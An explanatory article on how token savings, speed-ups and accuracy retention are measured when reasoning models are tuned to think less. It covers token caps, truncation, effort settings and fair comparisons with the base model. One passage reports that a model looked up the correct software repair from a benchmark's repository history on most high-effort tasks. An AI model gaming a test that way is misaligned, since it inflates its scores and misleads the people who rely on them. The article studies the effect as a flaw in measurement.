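# How token savings, speed-ups and accuracy losses are measured when a reasoning model is tuned to think less

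## What an efficiency claim says and how such models are made

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives its answer. The chain of thought consists of tokens, pieces of text about as long as a word or part of one, which the model generates one after another. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers takes far longer and costs more to run than one that writes 500. Since 2025 developers have been taking finished reasoning models, training them further to write shorter chains of thought, and publishing the results, claiming that the answers are as good as before. The model a developer starts from is the *base model*, and the further-trained version is its *derivative*. *Reasoning tokens* are the tokens of the chain of thought, and *output tokens*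 also include the tokens of the answer.

Caveman's announcement *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (30 November 2026) makes a typical efficiency claim. It reports that Caveling-2-Mini keeps 100.5% of its base model's accuracy, generates 43.1% fewer reasoning tokens, and reaches a finished answer an estimated 1.71 times faster on average. Accuracy, token count and time are different measurements, and a reader needs different information to believe each one.

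The token figure depends on which tokens the developer counted, on which questions, and how it averaged them. Caveman counted reasoning tokens per question across nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers and here total 3,935 questions. It calculated the cut on each benchmark, then averaged the nine cuts. For two further benchmarks with images, the same announcement gives a 54.0% cut in output tokens, which is a different measure from the 43.1% cut in reasoning tokens. The 43.1% also applies to only one effort setting, `xhigh`, and a user who wants less reasoning could turn down the base model's effort without retraining.

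"Accuracy kept" is the derivative's accuracy divided by the base model's, so a model can keep 100.5% and still have a mediocre score. If the base model got 700 of 1,000 questions right, the derivative got 703 or 704. A gap that small can easily be luck, because language models pick each token partly at random and the same model can score differently each time it takes a test. Caveman ran each benchmark once, apart from the mathematics competition AIME, which it ran twice. To interpret the result, the reader needs the number of questions and some idea of how much scores vary between runs. Without these, 100.5% means only that no overall loss showed up in a test of this size, which is a weaker claim than "no loss" and much weaker than "slightly better". An average over nine benchmarks can also hide a drop on one of them.

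The 1.71 is an estimate, close to what the token cut alone would imply. To trust a time figure, a reader needs to know whether anyone measured the time, on what hardware, and whether the measurement included reading the question and writing the answer as well as the reasoning. Token counts are a poor guide to time when the models differ in design. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares Caveling's base model with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Inkling 2 Mini used more output tokens per task (about 152,000 against about 110,000) but took less time (9.0 minutes against 38.2), largely because it uses far fewer of its weights for each token. A base model and its derivative normally share one architecture, so fewer tokens should at least mean less time when comparing those two.

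### Why reasoning models write so much

Reasoning models write long chains of thought because of how they are trained. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), describes the recipe that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published with its R1 model in January 2025. The model attempts problems in mathematics and programming, a program checks each final answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek also tried using the chain of thought as a training signal, but dropped it because it did not help. Rewarding the answer was enough for the model to learn to write explanations, recheck its steps and correct itself.

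That reward has no penalty for length, so a correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 50,000. If one more check corrects one answer in a thousand, training favours making that check every time, even though it changes nothing on the other 999 questions. As Raschka notes, R1 writes at length even when the prompt is simple.

When users raise the effort setting on current models, accuracy tends to rise with token use at first, then levels off while token use keeps growing. A developer who wants to shorten the chain of thought without losing accuracy has to cut only the tokens past the point where accuracy levels off, and that point differs from question to question.

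Researchers call the surplus *overthinking*. *DRP* (Jiang, Li and Ferraro, 2025) defines it as excessively verbose reasoning with redundant or unnecessary steps, and adds that it can lead a model to a wrong conclusion. It mostly looks like re-checking a finished answer or returning to a dead end. Caveman published an example in which Inkling-2-Mini and Caveling-2-Mini received the same easy programming task. Given ten or fewer friends' yes/no opinions on a list of items, they had to count the items that enough friends like. Inkling-2-Mini had the right method in its first few lines. It then checked the method by hand against the second example, misread a row, got 3 where the example gave 4, recounted and found the misreading. After that it drafted the whole program inside its chain of thought, debated whether to add an explanation, and wrote the program again as its answer. It used 778 reasoning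 tokens, while Caveling-2-Mini planned the solution in 48. Both answers were 149 tokens long and passed every test.

The example makes shortening look a little better than most questions would, because the re-checking caught only an error made during the re-checking itself. If the method had been wrong, the same recount would have corrected the answer, and the two chains of thought would have looked alike up to that point. Usually, a check can be identified as unnecessary only after the answer is known.

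In the extreme case, a model repeats the same stretch of reasoning, sometimes a single sentence, until it reaches the limit on how much it may generate. *ThinkingCap* (2026), the Czech company BottleCap AI's announcement of a version of Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B tuned to reason more briefly, reports such loops in 3.64% of the base model's responses, averaged over twelve benchmarks, and in 17% on one set of competition mathematics. The tuned model's average was 0.76%. Cutting these loops short doesn't reduce accuracy, because a looping response seldom ends in an answer.

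### Four ways to shorten the chain of thought

The most direct method is supervised training on short examples. A developer collects questions with a teacher model's reasoning and answers, then adjusts the student model's weights to make each next token in those texts more probable. Jackrong used this method in *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled* (2026), training on about 3,000 chains of thought, judging by the main dataset's name, from Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus. The aim was to replace the base model's repetitive reasoning on simple questions with a fixed habit of restating the request, numbering its parts and working through them in order.

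Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation, and Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, describes two ways this form of it goes wrong. The student can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. It can also make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, which leads to situations its training examples didn't cover, so the errors compound. Shortening the examples probably makes the compounding worse, since it removes the back-and-forth reasoning that might have caught the first mistake. Jiang and colleagues add that a student that reasons in long, self-correcting chains learns badly from a teacher with a terse, polished style.

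Reinforcement learning attacks the cause instead, by putting a price on length. In its simplest form the reward becomes

reward = correctness − λ × (number of tokens),

where correctness is 1 or 0 and λ is a small number that the developer picks. Suppose λ is 0.0001. A correct answer after 2,000 tokens earns 0.8, and a wrong guess after 100 tokens earns −0.01. But a correct answer that took 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, which is worse than the wrong guess. With a penalty of that size, training teaches the model to give up on exactly the questions that need long reasoning, and a benchmark made mostly of easy questions would not show it. A developer can soften the effect by lowering λ, or by varying it. Thinking Machines, the American laboratory behind the Inkling models, tied the token cost to the effort level that the prompt requested, according to Raschka, so that the model could still reason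 at length when a user asked for it.

Looping is a second hazard of this method. *Ornith 1.0 9B ThinkingCap*, an individual developer's derivative that uses 29% fewer tokens than its base model, comes with a warning that models trained under a length penalty often degenerate into repetition when they work as agents. Its developer tested both models on 24 prompts likely to provoke looping and found no loops, which can rule out frequent looping but not rare cases.

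In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are copies of the same model. The developer gives the teacher a question with an instruction to be brief, gives the student the question alone, and trains the student until its output matches the teacher's. The student then reasons briefly without the instruction. Because the short reasoning chains are already in the model's own style, this mostly avoids the style mismatch that occurs when the teacher is a different model. But if the model reasons worse when told to be brief, the student learns to reason that way by default.

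CoT-Valve, one of the methods Jiang and colleagues compare with their own, uses a similar idea without the instruction. It trains the model on its own chains of thought, at several lengths per problem, over successive rounds with shorter targets each time. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, CoT-Valve cut the average token count on the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 917 to 364, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.8%. On the harder MATH500, it cut tokens by less, from 2,486 to 1,975, and accuracy fell further, from 92.4% to 89.4%. DeepSeek used a related approach for its V4 model. According to Raschka, it trained separate versions under different length penalties and then distilled them into one model with several effort modes.

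Pruning edits the long chain of thought that the student wrote. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split each chain into steps and label every step with the skill it exercised, such as arithmetic or comparison. GPT-4o then kept each step, deleted it, rewrote it more concisely or merged it with its neighbours. It smoothed the result into continuous text in the student's own tone, and the student trained on that text. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 917 tokens to 328 on GSM8K, while its accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.1%. On the 2024 AIME competition it used 43% fewer tokens and solved 15 of 30 problems, the same number as before, although 30 problems are too few to conclude much.

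The weakness of this method is that the editor works from a finished solution. It deletes backtracks that led nowhere in that solution, and the student may learn to stop backtracking even on problems where it would help. How carefully the editor cuts also seems to matter. When the team skipped the division into steps, accuracy on GSM8K was 91.0%, slightly below the untouched model. All of these results are in mathematics.

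Developers also mix the methods, and some do not say which they used.

### The models used as examples, and who measures them

Four sets of releases from 2026 have public evaluation tables and recur as examples from here on.

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026. The model runs its middle layers three times for every token, which Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents as a way to reach the right answer in fewer tokens. But Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that the model used about 38% more output tokens than Qwen3.8 27B for the same score. Ten days after the release, the developer Caveman published Caveling-2-Mini, a model based on Inkling 2 Mini and intended to remove that surplus.

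BottleCap AI, a Czech company, made ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Sedlák's *Tomáš Mikolov a Jaroslav Beck vydali druhý AI model* reports that the company's backers include the language-model researcher Tomáš Mikolov. BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap-Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) claims 50% fewer reasoning tokens on average and attributes the reduction to "state-of-the-art finetuning algorithms" that it does not name. Opper's *ThinkingCap Qwen3.6 27B*, a vendor's catalogue entry, describes a training objective that rewards reaching the right answer efficiently. If so, the method would be reinforcement learning with some penalty on length, but BottleCap AI's own page does not confirm this.

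Working alone, Nobuyuki Horiuchi built *Qwick-3.5-9B* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B by training a small add-on to its weights, first on complete chains of thought and then with Step-DPO, a method that learns from preferences between better and worse reasoning steps. Horiuchi then searched among the resulting versions and made a final small adjustment to the weights. Horiuchi reports outputs roughly 20% to 55% shorter.

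Jackrong, another individual, has released a series of Qwen models distilled from Claude. The series includes the Qwen3.5-27B derivative described above and *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2* (2026), which Jackrong made from Qwen3.6-27B with the engineer Kyle Hessling. Commercial models usually show users only a summary of the reasoning, so Jackrong trained a small model to expand such summaries into full step-by-step chains, then trained Qwopus on about 14,000 of these reconstructions. The "Claude reasoning" in its training data was therefore written by a smaller model and may differ from Claude's actual reasoning.

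Efficiency claims come from people in very different positions. Large laboratories tend to build a short mode into the model itself as an effort setting, and university groups such as Jiang and colleagues publish methods. Most of the standalone derivatives come from small companies and from individuals who post them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model weights. Some of these makers also sell a product. BottleCap AI, which had shortened five models by October 2026, sells a "PRO" version of its Gemma derivative with an average cut of 62%. Jackrong paid for the training and testing personally. Download counts are a poor guide to how thoroughly a model was tested. Hugging Face counted 564,287 downloads in a month for Jackrong's Qwen3.5-27B derivative, whose page relies on benchmark runs by two users, and 92 for Qwick, whose page lists its own losses by benchmark and subject.

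Nearly all the numbers come from the models' makers. Caveman ran its comparison on its own hardware, and Artificial Analysis's figures are for the base model. Horiuchi chose the final version of Qwick for its short chains of thought on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The results table includes both benchmarks, which probably makes the model look slightly better than it is. The accuracy comparison for *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2* used only 350 questions, 50 from each of seven subjects, because its makers could not afford more.

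## Setting up a fair comparison with the base model

An efficiency claim compares a run of the base model with a run of the derivative, and any difference between the runs besides the weights can look like an effect of the training. Both models therefore need the same questions in the same format, and the same sampling settings, software, numerical precision, grader and length limit. Most developers try to do this. Caveman ran its two models with identical prompts, seeds and serving software, and BottleCap AI kept the base model's sampling settings for ThinkingCap. The length limit needs the most care because it can favour the shorter-thinking model even when it is the same for both.

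### Matching the two runs

Of the example releases, Qwick has the clearest record of its settings. Horiuchi compared it with one fixed version of its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, under three profiles, all with reasoning switched on and the same two filters on unlikely tokens (top-p 0.95, top-k 20).

| Profile | Benchmarks | Temperature | Presence penalty | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, IFEval, JMMLU | 1.0 | 1.5 | 32,768 |
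| V | MMMU (questions about images) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 32,768 |
| C | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.6 | none listed | 81,920 |

Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1.0 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The presence penalty lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared, which discourages repetition. It matters more here than in most comparisons because one benefit a derivative offers is that it stops loops, so running the base model without the penalty would put it at an unfair disadvantage. Horiuchi used the settings that Qwen's developers recommend, and replaced an earlier set of IFEval results that came from temperature 0. Anyone who checks the claim with Qwick's sample code will be using a different setup, since that code leaves out the presence penalty and caps responses at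 8,192 tokens.

Giving both models the same seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes each run repeatable. Chance still affects the comparison, because once the models produce different tokens, they continue from different text.

The prompt template is the fixed text that software wraps around a question to mark whose turn it is. Small differences in the template can have large effects. Raschka explains that the software turns off reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen3 models by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the response. If only one model's template included that block, the test would compare a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one.

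Precision is the number of bits that store each weight. Horiuchi's main results use 16 bits (BF16), but many people run smaller, compressed versions at home, and Qwick also comes in 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (NVFP4) forms. Of the 900 MMMU questions, the 16-bit base model got 664 right, 16-bit Qwick 671, 8-bit Qwick 655 and 4-bit Qwick 635. Compression also lengthened Qwick's output, from 4,799 tokens per question at 16 bits to 5,438 at 4 bits. The base model used 6,476. Comparing 4-bit Qwick with the 16-bit base model would therefore show a 16% token saving and a 3.2-point loss in accuracy, while comparing both models at 16 bits shows a 26% saving and a 0.8-point gain.

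Serving software, the program that runs the model, can also change scores. Schwartz (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3*, tested one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on programming tasks under several set-ups. The best early result, 46.0% of tasks solved, came from the serving program vLLM. Among versions in GGUF, a file format for running models locally, the 8-bit and 5-bit files beat the 16-bit one. Compression should not improve a model, so something else must have caused part of that gap. Time limits may be one cause, because the vLLM and 16-bit GGUF runs timed out far more often than the compressed ones. A time limit acts like a token cap and also favours whichever model finishes sooner.

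The grader can add noise to the scores. When MMMU's official grader cannot find a choice in a multiple-choice answer, it picks one at random. It did so 14 times for the base model and 21 times for Qwick. Without the random picks, the base model scores 662 and Qwick 667, which cuts Qwick's lead from seven questions to five. Horiuchi published the scores with and without the random picks.

Testing both models on the same questions can still be unfair if longer runs score higher by finding the answers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs whose original files include the project's history, and with it the correct repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its xhigh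 score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. On the original files, a version of the model trained to search less might appear to lose ability when it had only stopped looking up the correct repair.

### How a token cap turns brevity into accuracy

Every evaluation sets a token cap, because a looping model would otherwise run forever. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes what happens when a developer copies a cap from a test of models that don't reason. The chain of thought hits the cap before the model reaches its answer, and the grader marks the response wrong. The score then depends on the cap as much as on the model.

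*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much a token cap can affect accuracy. With a cap of 256 tokens, a model ran out of room on 59.2% of its answers and scored 51.55%. With a cap of 512, the same model ran out on 3.0% of the same questions and scored 92.04%. Doubling the cap again to 1,024 added 1.14 points.

A token cap can affect a base model and its derivative differently. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller sibling of Qwick's base model, on competition mathematics. During reinforcement learning, they stopped each attempt at about 8,000 tokens and gave it no reward if it had not produced an answer by then. They then tested both models on 60 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each problem, under a series of caps.

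| Token cap | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Derivative | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

With an 8k-token cap, the derivative is more than five times as accurate as its base model, but at 64k it is 22 points worse. The base model had been running out of tokens, on two thirds of the problems at 16k and on a third at 32k. The derivative barely used the extra tokens. Over three training runs like this one, derivatives averaged about 6,200 tokens under the 64k cap, while the base model averaged 27,300. Zavidnyi and colleagues use the term *budget internalization* for this tendency to stay near the training limit even when the cap is higher. They saw the same reversal with two other small models, from Google and NVIDIA.

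A user who has to stop at 8,000 tokens does benefit from the gain at that limit. But the gain isn't evidence that the tuned model kept its base model's ability, which is what "accuracy kept" suggests.

The accuracy loss also depends on the subject. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the 8k-trained model was only 2.2 points behind the base model at the 64k cap, using 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150. On LiveCodeBench it was 1.0 point behind, using 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320. But even at 64k, the base model ran out of tokens on 45% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so the one-point gap is weak evidence of how well it would do with enough tokens.

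BottleCap AI's table for ThinkingCap suggests a similar effect. Across its twelve out-of-domain benchmarks, 2.9% of the base model's responses were truncated, compared with 0.4% of ThinkingCap's. ThinkingCap scored 0.5 to 3.3 points lower than the base model on all seven benchmarks with a cap above 32,768 tokens. On the five with a cap of 32,768 or less, it scored 0.8 points higher on average, almost entirely because of LiveCodeBench, where it scored 84.3% and the base model 80.7%. The base model's chain of thought on LiveCodeBench averaged 15,744 tokens, nearly half the cap, so a fair number of its responses were probably truncated. BottleCap AI reports truncation only as a total, so the share on LiveCodeBench is unknown. The benchmarks differ in much besides their caps, and several of the gaps are small compared with the printed error bars, but the pattern is a good reason to rerun LiveCodeBench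 with a cap of 100,000 tokens.

The in-domain results raise the same doubt. ThinkingCap gained 1.0 point of accuracy on average, under caps of 8,192 and 15,000 tokens, while truncation fell from 1.6% to 0.03%. If the base model would have got most of its truncated answers right if it had finished them, the drop in truncation alone could account for the gain.

Qwick's largest gain is also on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 779 of 1,055 problems against 702 for its base model, a rise of 7.3 percentage points with 51% fewer tokens. The token cap was high, at 81,920, but if the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaves like the 4-billion-parameter sibling that Zavidnyi and colleagues tested, it will have hit the cap often. Much of the gain may therefore come from Qwick finishing programs that the base model ran out of tokens to write.

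A model can give shorter responses on average and still have more of them truncated. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts with checkable instructions such as a word limit, Qwick hit the 32,768-token cap 12 times and the base model 8 times. On MMMU the counts were 15 and 12. Qwick usually thinks less, but it still seems to produce a few runaway responses.

IFEval also shows that a token cap can matter as much as the difference under test. Qwick led by 0.37 points, or two prompts. Horiuchi then reran the base model's eight cut-off answers with a cap of 128,000, and its score rose by 0.74 points, or four prompts, which put it ahead. Horiuchi rightly warns against treating this as a matched comparison. Qwick's twelve cut-off answers were not rerun, and the serving layout changed, so some of the base model's reruns may have succeeded because it took a different path, not because it had more room.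 The rerun shows only that a two-prompt lead is too small to survive a change in the cap.

Token caps can also mislead when comparing different models. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason briefly and report in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* that these beat flagships such as Gemini 3.1 Pro "under matched reasoning-length budgets". A Kimi model with a trillion parameters averages exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and solves none of the problems, almost certainly because a cap of 2,048 cut off every response. Their own models ran under a cap of 8,192 tokens, and the shortened Qwen-4B averaged 2,253 tokens and solved a third of the same problems. The comparison therefore measures which model was trained to finish within a short token limit.

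Two additions to a results table would settle most of these doubts. The first is the truncation rate for each model on each benchmark, rather than a single total, because the rate depends heavily on the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that with a cap of 32,768 tokens, eight models were cut off on less than 1% of MATH-500 questions, while the four reasoning models among them were cut off on 7% to 11% of AIME questions.

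The other addition is a second cap. A developer should test once at the cap users will have and once at a cap high enough that the base model's truncation rate is near zero, or at least stops falling, which may happen well above zero. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 32K and again at 64K and found nearly the same truncation rate, so most of the responses that overran the lower limit also overran the higher one. Many such responses are probably loops. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) found a loop in 94% of the responses that used up 32,000 tokens before writing any code. Its models ran at temperature 0, which tends to encourage loops, so the share may be lower in ordinary use. A higher cap won't help a looping response finish, so if the tuned model loops less than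 the base model, the comparison should count that as an improvement.

### Cheaper ways to shorten the reasoning

A matched run shows whether the derivative thinks less than its base model, but not whether the retraining was worth doing. To justify the retraining, the derivative ought to beat the base model when a user turns down its effort setting, has the serving software cut its reasoning off after a chosen number of tokens, or asks it to be brief.

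Caveman also tested Caveling-2-Mini at low effort, where it kept 95.6% of the accuracy of its base model, Inkling 2 Mini, with 26.4% fewer reasoning tokens. At xhigh effort, it reached 100.5% of the base model's accuracy with 43.1% fewer reasoning tokens. Each comparison uses the same effort setting for both models. At low effort, the base model has probably already dropped much of its surplus reasoning, so further cuts start to remove reasoning that it needs.

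Caveman's results table doesn't compare Caveling at xhigh with Inkling 2 Mini at a lower setting, which is the choice a user faces. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, a guide to the first Inkling model, lists seven effort settings from `none` to `max`, with `medium` and `high` between `low` and `xhigh`. According to Raschka, Thinking Machines trained that model to accept effort as a number between 0 and 1. Caveman's example run at xhigh used 0.99. A tester could lower the number until Inkling 2 Mini used about 57% of its xhigh tokens, as Caveling does, and compare accuracy there. If the base model had lost three points, those points would be the benefit of the retraining, but if it had lost none, the retraining would have added nothing beyond what the effort setting already offers.

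The base model at a lower effort setting would probably be a strong baseline. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at each of their effort settings, using the same tasks and prompts. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, higher effort added no solutions, but the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh.

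The top setting isn't always the most accurate either. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, scored each model only on the tasks it completed at every setting. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved at each step, and the step from high to xhigh added between 1.9 and 11.5 points. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high, though the drop from medium to high is small enough to be chance. A derivative of a model like that should be compared with the base model at medium. Beating the base model at high would prove little, since medium already gives the same accuracy for fewer tokens.

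How well effort works as a control also varies with the task. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) found that length and accuracy changed smoothly with effort on eight reasoning benchmarks. On coding agents, more effort always produced more tokens, but accuracy levelled off or dipped at some middle settings. A tester therefore needs to measure the base model at several effort settings, since any single one might fall in a dip. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) similarly advises users to start at medium or high effort on a sample of their own tasks, and to pay for the next level only if the added accuracy justifies it.

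Switching reasoning off is a poor substitute in agents, which call the model repeatedly. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Running it with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much, because each call has to read the growing record of earlier steps. They got better results by starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only after a check showed the answer was wrong. This matched or beat the highest setting on every model and benchmark, but it needs a reliable check, which programmers often have and most other users don't.

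A *token budget* limits only the reasoning. When the chain of thought reaches the limit, the serving software closes it and makes the model answer. A token cap instead ends the whole response. Marie (2026) notes in *Reasoning Budgets vs. Structured CoT* that serving software can impose a budget on models without a built-in budget control, and that the model then has to answer from a chain of thought unlike those it saw in training.

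Forcing the base model to answer at the token limit can still work well. When Zavidnyi and colleagues did this to the untrained Qwen3.5-4B at 4,000 tokens, its accuracy was higher than when they cut it off, by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, 14.5 on LiveCodeBench and 8.9 on AIME. GPQA-Diamond's science questions are multiple choice, so a half-finished argument is often enough to pick an option, and lucky guesses will account for part of the gain. On competition mathematics, the base model mostly hadn't reached an answer by the limit, and training improved accuracy there far more than forcing did. In Twist and colleagues' programming tests, budgets improved results for the models that tended to run out of tokens, and did so more reliably than prompts that asked for less reasoning.

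The simplest way to shorten a model's output is to ask it to be brief. In a small test, a programmer who posts on Hacker News as max-t-dev compared the two words "be brief" with Caveman, a plugin for Anthropic's Claude Code that tells the model to write in clipped phrases. (The plugin shares its name with Caveling's developer.) The test used 24 prompts, and another copy of Claude graded the answers. "Be brief" produced 419 tokens on average and a quality score of 0.985, while the plugin's versions produced 401 to 449 tokens and scored 0.970 to 0.976. Each prompt ran only once per version, so the differences in quality are not meaningful, and both instructions shorten the answer but not the reasoning. The test is useful mainly as a warning that an elaborate method may do no better than a plain request.

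Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tried prompts that act on the reasoning itself. Telling Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to be concise and stay within a stated number of tokens shortened its reasoning by 12% to 17%. The number itself had little effect. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 increased the median length on GPQA-Diamond only from 3,741 tokens to 3,925. An instruction to reason concisely and put an early usable answer first worked better, cutting the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679, or 37%, on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwick's retraining saved 39.5% of tokens on the full MMLU-Pro. The two figures come from different models and different averages, so they don't rank the methods, but they are close enough that developers should report the result of a single instruction next to their own.

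### Comparing runs at the same stopping point

Suppose the derivative answers after 1,000 tokens while the base model is still working. If the base model is stopped there and made to answer, the derivative will probably do better. That isn't enough to conclude that the derivative's reasoning is better, token for token. Carlon and colleagues designed their study to test that kind of inference. They compared effort settings and prompts rather than retrained models, but the method would work just as well on a derivative.

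They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond and the 500 MMLU-Pro questions. For each question, they let the model finish at low or medium effort and counted its reasoning tokens. They then cut a high-effort run on the same question to the same length, closed both chains of thought in the same way, and recorded which answer option the model gave the highest probability. The lower-effort reasoning scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

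Most of that lead seems to come from lower-effort runs having finished. In a second analysis, Carlon and colleagues stopped every run at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which runs were complete. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished added between 3.4 and 15.8 points to the lead, the largest contribution in every comparison. Pairs in which both runs were still reasoning added between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and in none of the eight comparisons could they distinguish the difference within that group from zero. High effort could still be the more accurate setting when they let its runs finish.

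A finished run and an interrupted one are different kinds of evidence. A finished run ends when the model has an answer, whereas an interrupted run is cut off at an arbitrary point, perhaps one line before the decisive step. If the model is then forced to answer, its answer shows only what it had worked out so far. Finishing within a token limit therefore doesn't show that a model has outperformed one that was cut off there.

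Pairs in which neither run has finished give better evidence about the reasoning itself. With the concise instruction, Qwen3-14B's accuracy at 512 tokens rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, since the share of questions it had completed correctly by then rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But among the 2,476 pairs in which neither run had finished, the concise version was 2.7 points more accurate (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0), so the instruction probably also led the model to do useful reasoning earlier. By 2,048 tokens, the difference among unfinished pairs was 0.5 points (interval −4.8 to 5.5).

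Easy questions finish first, so the unfinished pairs consist increasingly of hard questions as the token limit rises. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on GPQA-Diamond were still going. A result for that group is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark, and a tester should always report how many runs the group contains.

The models were also less often confidently wrong when high-effort reasoning was interrupted than when lower-effort reasoning finished. They gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 0.2% to 11.7% of answers from the interrupted runs, compared with 20.9% to 36.0% of answers from the finished ones. Accuracy scores don't measure this difference, but it matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check.

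The equivalent test for a derivative is to cut off the base model's reasoning on each question at the length the derivative used, then force an answer. If the base model does about as well, the derivative has mainly learned when to stop, and a token budget might have achieved most of the saving. If the base model does much worse, the tester still needs the pairs in which neither model had finished to tell whether the derivative's reasoning gets further in the same number of tokens.

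## Counting the reasoning tokens saved

Even when two runs match in every other respect, the tester has to decide which tokens to count and how to average them over the questions. These choices can change the measured saving for the same pair of runs from 15% to 52%.

### Which tokens to count

The simplest way to measure whether a model thinks less is to count its reasoning tokens. Commercial providers charge the same price for reasoning and answer tokens, so counting both, as output tokens, comes closer to what a user pays for. A wider count adds the input tokens, meaning the question, any attached documents and, in an agent, the record of earlier steps.

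Most benchmark questions are short, so reasoning accounts for nearly all of the cost. *The Reasoning Tax* reports a median share of 94.7% across runs with reasoning on, and at that share halving the reasoning would cut the cost by about 47%. Agents spend a larger share on input. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that picks a model for each tool call, found that input accounted for 58% to 86% of the cost for most models, so halving the output would save only 7% to 21%. Even a large cut in output tokens reduces the cost by a smaller percentage. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a benchmark whose runs can last several hours, Qwen3.8-27B wrote 234,000 output tokens per run with reasoning on and 23,000 with it off. Output fell by 90%, but the cost fell by 78%, from $0.83 to $0.18.

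Shorter reasoning can also reduce the number of input tokens. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns, and Anthropic bills it as input when the model rereads it. A token saved early in a long conversation therefore saves money again on later turns, but a count of output tokens doesn't include those later savings.

Measured savings from the same run can differ widely depending on which tokens are counted. For *Qwopus3.6-27B-v2* on 350 MMLU-Pro questions, the average chain of thought fell from 1,680 tokens to 799, a cut of 52.5%, while total output fell from 738,238 tokens to 627,325, a cut of 15.0%.

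Longer answers could explain why reasoning fell by much more than output, if the derivative had learned to move its working out of the chain of thought and into the answer. If every response had contained reasoning of average length, the answers would have to average 429 tokens for the base model and 994 for Qwopus. But Qwopus's correct responses averaged only 919 tokens in total, reasoning included, which leaves roughly 120 for the answer.

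The likelier explanation is the responses that the 52.5% leaves out. Jackrong averaged only "normal thinking endings", where the model finished reasoning and went on to answer. This average excludes responses that loop or reach the token cap while still reasoning, but their tokens still count towards the total. The published averages are enough to estimate where the tokens went.

| Output tokens on the 350 questions | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwopus3.6-27B-v2 |
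|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | about 421,000 | about 267,000 |
| All other responses | about 317,000 | about 360,000 |
| Total | 738,238 | 627,325 |

Qwopus used 154,000 fewer tokens on its correct responses and 43,000 more on the rest, so more than half of its output went to questions it didn't answer correctly. Unclosed reasoning would produce that pattern, and about ten responses of 32,768 tokens each would fill the gap. Jackrong gives neither the token cap nor the number of unclosed responses, so this is an inference.

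These calculations use 294 correct answers for the base model and 291 for Qwopus, as implied by Jackrong's tokens-per-correct-answer figures. The accuracy table on the same page lists 297 and 306. Using those counts barely changes the token breakdown, but it makes Qwopus the more accurate model instead of the base model.

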